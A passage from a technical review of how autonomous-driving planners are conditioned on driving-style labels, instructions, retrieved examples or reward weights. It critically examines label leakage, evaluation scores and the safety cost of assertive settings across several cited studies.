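Suppose two invented clips look identical at the start, with the car moving at 5 metres per second behind a queue. In the first clip the queue clears, and the car covers 28 metres in four seconds. In the second the queue stays, and the car covers 12. A model that can't predict what the queue will do does best to predict 20 metres, and it is wrong by 8 metres each time. If the clips are labelled by average speed, the first averages 7 metres per second and gets "aggressive", and the second averages 3 and gets "conservative". A model that receives the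 label can predict both distances exactly. Yet the same person could have driven both cars in the same frame of mind, and the label helps because it encodes what the queue did.

This holds more generally. For the best possible predictor in a given scene, with squared error,

error without label = error with label + variance of the label groups' averages

The last term can't be negative, so any label computed from the path will lower the error or leave it unchanged, even if the label means only "covered over 20 metres". A real network may fall short of this ideal, but the effect is in the same direction. A lower path error therefore shows only that the label contains information about the path, which is already known because StyleDrive derives the label from the path.

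Labelling recordings by their outcome is still a sensible way to train a policy, because the policy has to learn which paths are fast before it can go faster at a user's request. But the lower error is not evidence that the labels capture a driver's style. The labels also can't improve forecasts once the car is on the road, because there is no recorded path from which to compute them.

It is hard to judge how much the leak contributes. AD-MLP has no cameras or other sensors for the scene and works only from the car's own state, such as its speed. It gained only 2.0%, and its error at two seconds rose slightly, from 0.503 to 0.510, even though a hint about the future should be especially valuable to a model that can't see the traffic. Hao and colleagues conclude that a model without perception can't use the style information. Another possibility is that the labels add little information about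 the path beyond the car's current speed, which AD-MLP already has. That would fit the audit, and it would mean that both the leak and any real style signal are small in most of these models.

### Labelling drivers from their other trips

Researchers could separate style from leakage by using several trips from each driver. They would set one trip aside, rate the driver's style from the others, and give the model that rating when it predicts the trip they set aside. The label could then improve the prediction only through something that lasts from one trip to the next.

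The experiment would need control runs. One would use the same network with the labels shuffled between drivers, to measure what the extra layers contribute. Another would use labels from the test clip itself, and its advantage over labels from other trips would roughly show the size of the leak. The researchers would also have to compare driving in similar cars and conditions, because a driver's vehicle and commute also carry over from one trip to the next.

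StyleDrive can't support this test because it has no IDs that track drivers across recordings, a limitation Wang and colleagues note in their DriveDNA paper. *Driving Like Yourself* describes the shortage of real-world data labeled by individual driver as an obstacle for the whole field.

DriveDNA itself comes closest. In one of its tasks, a model uses five seconds of driving to predict the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path up to five seconds ahead. Wang and colleagues compare a personalised version, which also receives a few minutes of the same driver's recordings, with the same design without them. For drivers not in the training data, the extra recordings reduced the error at five seconds by about 0.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across three training runs. When the results were broken down by driver, the gains in point accuracy were centred near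 zero, and only 51% of the drivers benefited.

That is far below the 14.2% for DiffusionDrive, and below the 2.0% for AD-MLP. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies predict different quantities from different data, and the five seconds of history may already reveal much of how the person is driving at that moment. Still, the known gain from driver information that can't leak is small. Personalisation improved the predicted probabilities more consistently than the single best guess, which makes sense if style mostly changes how often a driver does something, such as taking a tight gap, and rarely determines what they do next.

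The DriveDNA results also show how much of an apparent style can come from the surroundings. Situation type, speed range and vehicle together explained 29% to 60% of the variance in simple behaviour statistics. In Wang and colleagues' test on matched pairs of recordings, simple descriptors scored 0.550, close to guessing, and the best learned model scored 0.811. Matching lowered the score of a video-only model from 0.937 to 0.675, probably because the model had been recognising places.

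### How consistent people are

Labelling drivers from other trips can work only if people drive consistently. Traffic psychologists usually make this consistency part of the definition of driving style. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) summarises a review by Sagberg and colleagues, which found three elements common to the definitions in the literature: style differs between people or groups, is a stable habit, and is a choice. The reviewers kept the first two and dropped the requirement that the choice be conscious. On this definition, whether the behaviour in a clip lasting a few seconds is part of a style depends on what the driver does the rest of the time.

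People driving under the same conditions differ consistently from one another. Itkonen and colleagues had 15 people follow a simulated car for about 30 kilometres each. The simulator controlled the steering, and the leading car went through every ordering of four target speeds. Drivers who kept a shorter headway also drove with more acceleration and jerk, and a single underlying factor accounted for 91% of the differences between drivers on the three measures. This is probably because a driver close behind has to copy each change of speed promptly, while one further back can smooth it out.

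This matters for H and P because harshness and closeness seem to go together when humans follow other cars. DiffusionDriveV2 has an H of 2.70 but a P of −0.15, so its harshness probably differs from that of a person who follows closely. The comparison is rough because P mixes headway with other distances.

Two other studies estimated how much of the variation comes from differences between people. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) analyses drivers who responded repeatedly to the same leading-car movements. Differences between drivers made up 75.3% of the residual variance, and differences between one driver's own repetitions the other 24.7%. In the simulator experiment of *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of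 the variance in the main driving measures, compared with 2–10% for the road layout, the share of automated trucks and the order of the drives. The researchers also detected no differences in how people's following margins responded to more automated trucks, which suggests that those who followed closely continued to do so.

These shares would probably be lower on real roads. In an experiment where everyone faces nearly the same traffic, little varies except the driver. On real roads, people also change how they drive in response to red lights, queues, empty roads and rain.

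A person's driving style can change during a trip, even in similar traffic. *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives* followed 17 people through largely identical simulated trips. Most were cautious at the start and end and more aggressive in between, while four were frequently aggressive. *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (2023) describes each of 100 test drivers as a mixture of styles. In its examples, an aggressive driver and a calm one both change style during a trip, but the aggressive driver remains more aggressive both in town and on the highway.

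A study of ride-hailing drivers in China, *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics*, appears to contradict this, but most of the changes it found were small. It sorted drivers into three risk groups by the mean and spread of their speed, acceleration and deceleration. Across different times of day, 31.79% stayed in the same group, 3.93% changed significantly, and the rest shifted slightly. Traffic also affects these measures, so someone who works through the rush hour and then on empty evening streets would change speed, and perhaps group, without any change of habit.

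A comparison drive can help separate a driver's own style from the effect of the route. *Tracking risk-taking behind the wheel*, a simulator pilot study, compared drives with and without an added event that called for a decision. In three situations the event made no significant difference, and the study suggests that the route itself determined how people drove there. The most sensitive measures recorded how far drivers slowed from their maximum or average speed. A label based on such reactions might reflect the driver better than one based on average speed.

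Any such label would need to be based on a good deal of driving. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) split each recorded trajectory in half and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to both halves. The two halves of a long trajectory gave more similar parameters than trajectories from different drivers did, but this consistency was not visible in short trajectories. One possible explanation comes from the repeated car-following data, in which a driver's deviations from their usual behaviour were still correlated at 0.57 five seconds later. A driver who happens to be following more closely than usual at the start of a short clip will probably still be close at the end, so following closely will look like that driver's habit.

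A standard formula from test theory shows how averaging helps. If a share r of the variation between single clips comes from stable differences between drivers, then for the average of n independent clips the share is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r were 0.05, a value invented for illustration, the driver would account for 5% of the variance between single clips. That share would rise to 51% for averages of 20 clips and 84% for averages of 100. Clips from the same trip share traffic and the driver's mood, so in practice researchers would need more clips to reach these shares.

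Studies of driver monitoring suggest that assessing how someone drives takes a lot of data. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* reports that measures of speeding and phone use settled after roughly 50 to 120 trips for most drivers, though no single number suited everyone. For professional bus drivers, *Optimal Duration of In-Vehicle Data Recorder Monitoring to Assess Bus Driver Behavior* reports that the rate of undesirable events took 130 to 170 hours of recording to stabilise, depending on the equipment. Such events are rare, so a continuous measure such as headway should settle sooner. Recognising a driver takes much less data. DriveDNA's best model did it with five minutes of reference driving, but recognising a driver does not show how assertive they are.

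## Training a policy to follow a style label or instruction

A policy can learn from a style label even if the label is noisy. The simplest method is to feed the label to the planner along with the scene, as Hao and colleagues did with four existing models for StyleDrive. Later systems take the style as a written instruction, or as recorded examples of people driving that way. With any of these methods, developers need to check whether the car drives differently when the style changes, and what gets worse as a result.

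### Joining a style vector to the planner

Suppose a planner has condensed the scene into a list of 256 numbers, x (the size is illustrative). The developer appends the style to x as a one-hot vector s, such as (1, 0, 0) for aggressive. A small network then turns the 259 numbers back into 256, so the rest of the planner can stay as it was. Before its nonlinear step, the first layer of that network computes

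W·x + V·s + b

where W, V and b are weights that the network learns. Because s contains a single 1, V·s picks out one column of V. Each style therefore adds its own fixed list of numbers, the same in every scene. Later layers can still make the effect depend on the scene, for example by letting the aggressive numbers raise the speed only when the road ahead is clear.

Training is ordinary imitation learning with s as an extra input. It fits the aggressive column of V to reduce the error on clips labeled aggressive. When the car drives by itself, the user or developer sets s by hand. Because s has only three settings, a sliding scale needs a different kind of input.

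Each clip has only one label, so the model never sees exactly the same scene driven in two styles. If a clip from a junction is labelled normal, the data contain no aggressive path for that moment, and the model must infer one from other clips.

Hao and colleagues added the style vector at a different point in each model. AD-MLP receives it with the car's speed and other motion data, and TransFuser receives it just before predicting the path. WoTE receives it where the model predicts corrections to its paths, and DiffusionDrive receives it in the part that outputs the path. In the three models with sensors, the style can therefore change how the car responds to the scene but not how the model perceives it. Hao and colleagues trained each model for the same number of passes over the data with the vector as without it.

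### A score that changes with the label

NAVSIM's overall score, PDMS, applies the same limits to every path. Hao and colleagues object that this can penalise a path for being assertive, so they adjust three parts of the score to the style label and leave the collision and drivable-area parts unchanged.

- Comfort: the limits on acceleration and jerk are 20% looser for aggressive clips and 20% tighter for conservative ones.
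- Time to collision: a path fails below 0.8 seconds if the clip is aggressive, 1.0 if normal and 1.2 if conservative.
- Progress: the score compares the car's distance with the recorded driver's, not with that of a rule-based planner.

The new progress score is

max( 0, 1 − 1.2 × ((d − h) / R)² )

where d is the distance the car covers in four seconds, h is the distance the human covered, and R is a tolerance that grows from 3 to 7 metres with h. If the human covered 20 metres, R is 5. A car that covers 22 metres scores 0.81, and so does one that covers 18. At 25 metres the score is 0. "Progress" here therefore means closeness to the recorded distance, and going further than the human is no better than falling short.

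When the limits change with the driving style, the score misses some changes in risk. A path that comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision fails in a normal clip but passes in an aggressive one, though the other road user has the same margin in both. A developer could train an aggressive setting that cuts the smallest margin from 1.0 to 0.8 seconds, or brakes harder within the extra 20%, without losing points. To compare the safety of two settings, researchers need to use the same limits for both.

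The adjusted score can also fail to detect a policy that ignores the style. It does not penalise driving that is too safe or too smooth, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, so a smooth path with wide margins passes the comfort and time-to-collision limits under all three labels. The score does penalise both too much and too little progress, but a policy with no style input can still do well on progress by accurately predicting how far the human went.

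Hao and colleagues compare the adjusted and original scores across style-conditioned versions of TransFuser, WoTE and DiffusionDrive. The adjusted score has a range of 3.01 points, compared with 2.48 for the original, which they cite as evidence that it is more sensitive to style. However, these ranges are differences between models. For progress, the reported range of 7.57 is TransFuser's 84.95 minus WoTE's 77.38. The wider range therefore shows that the adjusted score separates the three architectures more clearly. Testing its sensitivity to style would require comparing one model at several style settings.

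### One style in every scene

Hao and colleagues' test of DiffusionDrive with one fixed label in every scene comes closer to this. The parts of the score show more than the totals for the three fixed labels, which lie within a point of each other:

| Style input | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aggressive | 97.38 | 93.20 | 92.01 | 99.62 | 84.01 |
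| Always normal | 97.66 | 93.32 | 92.16 | 99.83 | 84.21 |
| Always conservative | 98.23 | 93.59 | 94.98 | 99.87 | 81.36 |
| Label of each clip | 97.81 | 93.45 | 92.81 | 99.85 | 84.84 |
| Model without style input | 96.66 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 99.73 | 80.39 |

The collision score is 2.62 points below 100 under "aggressive" and 1.77 points below under "conservative", so the aggressive shortfall is about 50% larger. Both rows use the same network, scenes and definition of a collision, so the difference comes from the style input. The shortfalls aren't crash rates, because NAVSIM weights collisions by type and its replayed traffic never reacts.

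Time to collision shows a similar gap, with shortfalls of 7.99 and 5.02 points. Hao and colleagues do not state outright whether the limits in this test followed the forced label or the clip's own label, but their description of the score suggests the clip's own. If the limits followed the forced label, the aggressive setting did worst despite having the loosest limit, and the real gap would be larger.

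The style input affects how the network drives, since every safety measure improves from aggressive to normal to conservative. The steps are uneven. Moving from normal to aggressive lowers the time-to-collision score by 0.15 points, while moving from normal to conservative raises it by 2.82. In practice, the conservative setting is distinct, but normal and aggressive are hard to tell apart. This fits the labels, since the aggressive class probably includes a lot of ordinary driving and most conservative clips are nearly stationary.

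The progress score is slightly lower under "aggressive" than under "normal". With the adjusted score, this means only that the aggressive setting's distances were no closer to the human ones, whereas with the original PDMS it would have meant that the setting got no further along the road. Hao and colleagues attribute the peak at "normal" to the large share of normal clips, which makes sense because the "normal" input then matches the recorded driver most often.

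The formula still allows a rough estimate of how far apart the settings are. If the normal setting is right on average, R is 5 metres, and each of the other settings shifts every path by a fixed distance of its own, then a shift of about 20 centimetres over four seconds would explain the loss of 0.20 points under "aggressive", and about 80 centimetres would explain the loss of 2.85 under "conservative". The real shifts may be larger, because going further lowers the score in normal clips but raises it in aggressive ones. Hao and colleagues do not give the average distance for each setting, which would show the differences directly.

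The aggressive setting also has a better collision score than the model without a style input (97.38 against 96.66). The conditioned version's other changes, including its extra layers, together improved the score by more than the choice of style changed it. A developer who compared a new aggressive profile only with the previous software could therefore conclude that the profile was safe, and miss that the new software would be even safer on its normal setting.

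Adding the style vector made AD-MLP, which has no sensor data about the scene, perform worse. Its adjusted score fell from 63.72 to 60.02, mainly because it left the drivable area more often (its drivable-area score fell from 77.68 to 73.23). The model did use the vector, since its progress score rose a little and its average error against the human path fell slightly. The label may have helped it predict how far to go, but it still had no information about where the road went.

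### Putting the style into words

A vision-language-action model takes images and text and produces a path or control commands, so the user can state the style in a sentence. In *StyleVLA*, Gao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on five styles: default, balanced, comfort, sporty and safety. The driving examples for every style came from a conventional planner, not from human drivers. The planner generated many candidate paths, discarded those the car could not physically follow, and chose the one with the lowest weighted sum of jerk, departure from the desired speed, closeness to obstacles and risk from areas hidden from view. The weights depend on the style. Departure from the desired speed has a weight of 1.00 for "sporty" and 0.30 for "safety", while closeness to obstacles has a weight of 0.60 for "sporty" and 2.00 for "safety".

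The language model thus learns to imitate a set of presets. One advantage of the planner is that it can drive the same scene in all five styles, which recorded traffic cannot offer. But in dense traffic it often chose much the same path whatever the weights. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only the samples whose speed, acceleration and jerk were typical of their own style, about 76,000 of 116,400. This filter doesn't check whether a sample differs from the other styles, and a path can be typical of two styles at once. In the filtered data, sporty driving averages 7.32 metres per second and comfort driving 7.21, a difference of 1.5%. Sporty driving also has slightly lower typical acceleration (0.558 against 0.585 m/s²). Only "safety" is clearly different in speed, averaging 6.39 metres per second.

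The trained model received an image, the car's recent motion, a goal and a style command in which only the name of the style changed. Gao and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it stayed within 1 metre, on average, of the planner's path for that style. The model succeeded in 39.47% of cases with a top-down image and 38.60% with a camera view. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model without this training, succeeded in 16.38% and 17.65% respectively. The test was open-loop, so the car never acted on a plan. The results are also weak evidence that the model follows the style command, because the average sporty path is only 60 centimetres longer than the average comfort path. A model that could not tell these two styles apart might often succeed anyway. Gao and colleagues describe their overall score as including adherence to style, but its components measure closeness to the planner's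 path and physical consistency.

In *PADriver*, Kou, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested instructions in a closed loop, using a simple simulator that shows a four-lane motorway from above. Their model chooses among five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. The instructions are close to commands. "Fast" means maintain speed and avoid slowing down, "normal" means drive safely and comfortably without frequent lane changes, and "slow" means avoid speeding up and change lane as little as possible. Before choosing, the model writes a short description of the scene and either gives each action a danger level from 0 to 9 or marks it as not possible.

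The model learned the danger levels from a formula based on the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles. How much danger it accepts then depends on the style, though not by a fixed rule. In one worked example, the model is told to put safety and comfort first, but it changes lane to the right, which it rates at danger level 5, even though it rates a change to the left at 1.

Kou and colleagues ran each mode on 30 traffic situations lasting 30 seconds each:

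| Mode | Runs completed | Average speed (km/h) | Average danger level of chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 29 of 30 | 66.5 | 1.36 |
| Normal | 25 of 30 | 72.5 | 1.75 |
| Fast | 17 of 30 | 86.8 | 3.22 |

The policy followed the instruction but failed far more often in fast mode, 13 times compared with once in slow mode. Normal mode had five failures, and its difference from slow mode could be due to chance. The speeds cover only completed runs. The benchmark counts a gap of 5 metres as safe, which is a headway of about 0.2 seconds at fast mode's average speed, and fast mode kept even that gap in only 67% of frames. The simulator is much simpler than a road, so the failure rates are weak evidence about real cars.

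*Drive My Way* allows less direct language. For each of twenty scenarios in CARLA it has nine instructions, covering three styles at three levels of directness, so the model has to connect a remark such as "I'm in a rush" with a way of driving. It learns this by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is

w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

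The safety reward is 1 if the time to collision stays above a limit and 0 otherwise. The efficiency reward is highest at a preferred speed and falls above and below it. The comfort reward is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. Given the scenario and the instruction, a language model such as GPT-5 proposes the weights, the limits and the preferred speed, so its output determines how much safety margin a hurried user may give up. If it lowered the time-to-collision limit from 2 seconds to 1.5 (invented values), a manoeuvre with 1.7 seconds to spare would no longer lose the safety reward. The policy has little freedom to use a lower limit, because it only adds a correction to the speed and steering of its ordinary driving.

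### Retrieving examples of a style

In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) object that a reward chosen by a language model reflects the model's assumptions about a style rather than how people drive when asked to adopt it. They had 15 people drive routes in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals, each route three times, once per style, in random order. The conservative instruction was to keep to 10–15 mph on surface streets and yield whenever possible. The neutral one was to obey traffic law and drive at a reasonable speed. The aggressive one was to go as fast as possible without crashing, which included tailgating and cutting off merging vehicles. As in UAH-DriveSet, the drivers were acting out the styles, but the driver and route stayed the same across styles. Over 55 routes, average speed was 9.8 mph in the conservative drives, 13.2 mph in the neutral ones and 17.5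 mph in the aggressive ones.

The recordings go into three databases, one per style. While the car drives, the system repeats these steps:

1. It turns the current camera image, speed, throttle, steering, braking and route command into a list of numbers.
2. It searches the database of the chosen style for the two recorded moments whose numbers are most similar.
3. It puts those two moments in front of the current scene in the model's input. Each includes the image, the driver's recent speed and throttle, a comment on the situation, and the path driven over the next 2.5 seconds.
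4. The model predicts a path and speed for the current scene, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking.

The model has to infer the style from the two examples because it never receives the style's name. The user changes the style by changing the database.

The search must not confuse scenes that look alike but call for different driving, such as two similar junctions where one driver turns and the other goes straight on. Srewa and colleagues train it on sets of three: a moment, a good match, and a moment that should not match. The loss for each set is

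max( 0, distance to match − distance to non-match + 0.3 )

The loss is zero only when the lookalike is at least 0.3 further away than the match. If the match is at a distance of 0.5 and the lookalike at 0.6, the loss is 0.2. Lookalikes count double in training.

Srewa and colleagues point out that a model barely responds to such examples unless it has been trained to use them, so they fine-tuned SimLingo, an existing vision-language-action model for driving, with examples in its input. They tested it on Bench2Drive, whose routes are not in the databases. Bench2Drive's Driving Score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for collisions, red-light violations and other infractions.

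The model scored 88.95 when it was given no style and retrieved examples from a database of drives by a rule-based expert, compared with 85.07 for the original SimLingo. SimLingo with the same fine-tuning but no retrieval scored 85.08, so the improvement seems to come from the retrieved examples. With only one example, the score was 81.55, so the fine-tuned model depends on what the search finds. Using two examples lengthens each planning step from 480 to 558 milliseconds.

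For the style test, Srewa and colleagues followed the procedure of *Drive My Way* and took the figures for the other three methods from that paper. The table gives the conservative value first, then the aggressive one:

| Method | Average speed (m/s) | Increase | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, told the style by name | 7.21 → 7.66 | 6.2% | 78.18 → 78.56 |
| StyleDrive-like baseline | 6.82 → 7.23 | 6.0% | 77.02 → 75.68 |
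| Drive My Way | 6.18 → 7.72 | 24.9% | 82.72 → 79.50 |
| PersonaDrive | 5.05 → 6.05 | 19.8% | 89.62 → 88.69 |

PersonaDrive responds to the style about three times as strongly as the prompted SimLingo, and its Driving Score hardly changes. *Drive My Way* varies its speed even more, but nearly all of the difference is between neutral (6.34) and aggressive, and its Driving Score drops by about three points between those two settings. The StyleDrive-like baseline, which turns each instruction into a style condition, changes speed no more than SimLingo does when prompted with only the style's name.

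The comparison with SimLingo does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because PersonaDrive was trained on three styles of human driving and the prompted SimLingo was not. To measure what the databases add, researchers would have to fine-tune SimLingo on the same recordings, with the style given as a word or a one-hot vector. Naming the style in SimLingo's prompt may also have harmed its driving, since its score without a style prompt is about seven points higher, though the two scores come from different papers.

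"Aggressive" is also relative, since PersonaDrive's aggressive setting is slower on average than the conservative setting of every other method in the table. Slow driving may account for part of PersonaDrive's high Driving Score. But its lower average speed is hard to reconcile with its score on Bench2Drive's efficiency measure, which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic and on which it beats SimLingo. The two teams may have calculated average speed differently, so the change in speed between a method's settings is more reliable than the speeds themselves.

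The 19.8% increase is also only a quarter of the 79% difference between the human drives, though the routes differ. This may be because the search uses the car's current speed, so when the car is moving slowly, it tends to return moments when the aggressive drivers were also moving slowly. The difference can still be large in a single situation. On one test route, the car pulled into the oncoming lane under the aggressive setting and passed a cyclist at almost 19 metres per second (68 km/h), while under the conservative setting it stayed behind at 1 to 3 metres per second. The Driving Score treats these two runs alike if neither involves an infraction.

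### When the policy ignores the style

The most direct way to check whether a policy ignores its style input is to change only the style in a fixed scene and compare the paths. A small difference is sometimes correct, because a car stuck in a queue should do much the same in every mode. The test is most useful in scenes where people who received different instructions drove differently, and PersonaDrive's repeated drives provide such scenes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists developing tests that faithfully measure instruction following and safety as one of the field's unsolved problems.

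A policy may ignore the style input because another input predicts the recorded action better. Kou and colleagues had this problem when they gave their model the car's own past actions. "Keep going" is by far the most common action in their data, so a model that copies the previous action is usually right in training. Their model completed 3 of 30 runs with the image alone and none when they added the past actions. They conclude that it had learned to repeat itself. A style input would add little to such a model's predictions, since the previous action already reflects how the recorded person was driving.

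A policy that follows the style setting may stop doing so after a seemingly unrelated design change. Kou and colleagues also tried a version that received the car's past positions but not its past speeds. In fast mode, it averaged 66.0 km/h, slightly less than the final design did in slow mode. It also completed 23 runs, compared with the final design's 17 in fast mode. A developer who looked only at completed runs would have preferred this version, even though its fast mode had lost much of its speed. Developers therefore need to repeat the style test after every change to the model.

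*Drive My Way* tries to keep the policy from learning to ignore its style input, at least for its profiles of individual drivers. During training, it pairs each driver with the least similar one and rewards the policy for different actions in the same scene depending on whose profile it receives. A policy that ignored the profile would lose reward for one of the two drivers. Imitation alone doesn't add this penalty, because each recorded moment has only one driver and one correct action.

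### When nobody recorded that style in that kind of place

A policy that follows style labels well in general may still have few or no examples of a style to learn from in a particular kind of place. In StyleDrive, every car park clip is labelled "normal". At unprotected intersections, 2.0% of clips are conservative, or about 28 clips in a dataset of nearly 30,000. Merges from a side road have about 25 conservative clips. Inside roundabouts, there are no conservative clips and about three aggressive ones.

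The user can still select any style in these places, and the network will produce a path. If the style is given as a one-hot vector, the network adds the weights it learned for that style in other places. Many of StyleDrive's aggressive clips come from internal roads, so an aggressive setting in a car park may make the car drive as it would past a hotel entrance, which might be reasonable. A conservative setting at an unprotected intersection is more worrying, because many conservative clips show a car that barely moves, and a car that hesitates halfway through a turn is in danger.

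Rare labels also give the network little reason to learn the style in the first place. Suppose that conservative drivers at some type of junction cover 12 metres less in four seconds than the others, and that a share p of the clips there is conservative. With squared error, the most that the label can save on average is

p × (1 − p) × 12²

This value is 36 if half of the clips are conservative but only 2.8 if 2% are, so training does little to correct a network that ignores the label at this junction. An average over the whole test set will hardly reveal the problem. Unprotected intersections make up 4.6% of StyleDrive's clips, and if the test set has the same share, a 10-point drop in the collision score there would lower the overall collision score by less than half a point.

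Retrieval has a similar weakness, because PersonaDrive's search always returns the two most similar moments, even if neither is very similar. Srewa and colleagues chose routes whose scenario types also occur in Bench2Drive, so their results do not show what happens when a type is missing from the aggressive database. But the search calculates a similarity score for each example, and a developer could use it to return the car to its neutral setting when the match is poor. A one-hot policy produces no comparable score, so its developer would have to count the training clips for each combination of style and place, and decide in advance where the car should not offer a choice.

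## Style as a continuous setting

A policy trained on StyleDrive's three labels has only three settings. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes end-to-end systems for often relying on predefined styles like these or needing continuous feedback from the user. A continuous scale would let a user ask for slightly brisker driving and let a developer measure how risk grows along the scale. Researchers have built such scales from the weights in a reward function and from the difference between two planners. Fine-tuning on aggressive human driving also gives a scale, but only the developer can set it, during training.

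### Reward weights as an input

As in *Drive My Way*, the reward is a weighted sum of terms such as progress, comfort and collisions. If the weights never change, the policy learns a single compromise. To get a range of styles, the developer draws new weights for each simulated drive, uses them to calculate the reward, and also gives them to the policy as an input. The policy learns how to get a high reward under each set of weights. After training, the developer can change how the car drives by changing the input weights.

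Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based policy this way in *Crisp-Drive*. The policy first practises inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop after each action. After 100,000 imagined three-second drives, it continues training in CARLA. A single style number sets the weights for collisions, drifting from the lane centre, passing checkpoints on the route and reaching the destination. Han and colleagues write that all styles share one target speed, but they also list target speed among the quantities they rescale for the style input, so it is unclear whether target speed varies with style.

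The penalty for a collision is w × v, where w is the collision weight and v is the car's speed at impact. In an invented example, taking a gap earns 2 points for extra progress, and a crash there would happen at 10 metres per second. With a weight of 20, the crash penalty is 200 points, so taking the gap raises the expected score if the probability of a crash is below 1%. With a weight of 5, that threshold rises to 4%. If a developer makes the car more assertive by lowering this weight, the policy learns to accept more crash risk for the same progress. The penalty is also a crude measure of harm, because it only doubles when the impact speed doubles, while the energy of the impact quadruples, and because it is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a parked car.

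In the second stage, the simulator runs six drives for each combination of style and situation. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts each drive's total reward G into

advantage = (G − mean of the six) / standard deviation of the six

and makes the actions from drives with a positive advantage more likely. All six drives share the same weights, so a style with large penalties does not dominate the training. This step made a big difference to how well the policy followed the style input. Han and colleagues' measure of how much the paths differ between styles was 0.151 after the first stage and 0.524 after the second. Extending the first stage instead raised it only to 0.173.

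Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the collision penalty's size. If five drives earn the same reward and the sixth crashes, the sixth gets an advantage of −2.24 however large the penalty is. The collision weight therefore matters at this stage only when the drives also differ in something else, such as progress.

Han and colleagues ran three points on the scale over the same Bench2Drive routes:

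| Ability tested | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 38.1 | 45.2 | 50.8 |
| Overtaking | 45.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Emergency braking | 80.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Giving way | 65.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Traffic signs | 72.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Average | 60.0 | 65.0 | 61.2 |

The aggressive setting is better at merging and overtaking, and worse at braking, giving way and obeying signs. Its average is still slightly above the conservative setting's because the average gives equal weight to failed overtakes and failures to give way. The system's headline Driving Score of 84.12 appears to belong to the moderate setting, since it was published with that setting's ability scores. Results for three settings also can't show whether the driving changes smoothly between them.

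The team then put the policy on a small, slow automated vehicle and tested each style in 60 runs involving oncoming vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and turns. The aggressive style had five collisions, and the other two had one each. If style made no difference, the aggressive runs would have at least five of the seven collisions about 4% of the time. The average smallest clearance was 1.41 metres in the conservative style and 0.94 metres in the aggressive one. The collision counts are small and the vehicle was slow, but the results are consistent with the braking and giving-way scores.

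### A whole population of styles

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used reward weights on a much larger scale at Apple. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, up to 150 road users share a map, and one neural network drives them all. Learning by meeting copies of oneself in this way is called self-play. The policy is

π( a | W, S, A, C )

which gives the probability of each action a from the surrounding map W, the vehicle's own state S, the other road users A and a list of conditions C. The list includes the vehicle's size and handling, and the reward weights. The weights cover reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying aligned with the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and keeping within limits on acceleration and jerk.

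The simulator draws separate weights for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each road user receives only its own conditions and has to cope with whatever the others do. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. After training, the developer can change a single weight, for example lowering the red-light weight to make the policy more willing to run a red light to reach its goal. A manufacturer would have to block settings like this before offering the range to customers.

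The study's best-known safety figure applies only to the cautious end of this range. In simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For that test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and gave every road user weights that put safety first. An assertive setting would need its own figure, measured among drivers with ordinary weights. The comparison with American drivers, who have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, is also rough, because the simulated vehicles do not have to recognise objects in camera images.

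The same policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without further training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that the benchmarks use different standards for good driving. The CARLA benchmark penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, which is built from recorded driving, ignores red lights and rewards progress. A setting that gives little weight to red lights could therefore score well on nuPlan.

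Varying the weights also seems to help the policy handle unfamiliar drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play with a fixed reward. They almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves, but they were less safe in traffic driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and more training did not close the gap. The paper calls GIGAFLOW's randomised weights highly effective against this problem, but notes as a drawback that they need a lot of training.

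*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a smaller project, applied ideas from GIGAFLOW to a map of Tartu, Estonia, and had more trouble. The reward weights produced the intended variety of driving, but the policies exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault is particularly serious for an assertive setting, because a car that relies on others to brake when it pulls out is safe only if they do. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about self-play in general, warning that policies that maximise a reward may become unable to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would.

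### Fine-tuning on aggressive human driving

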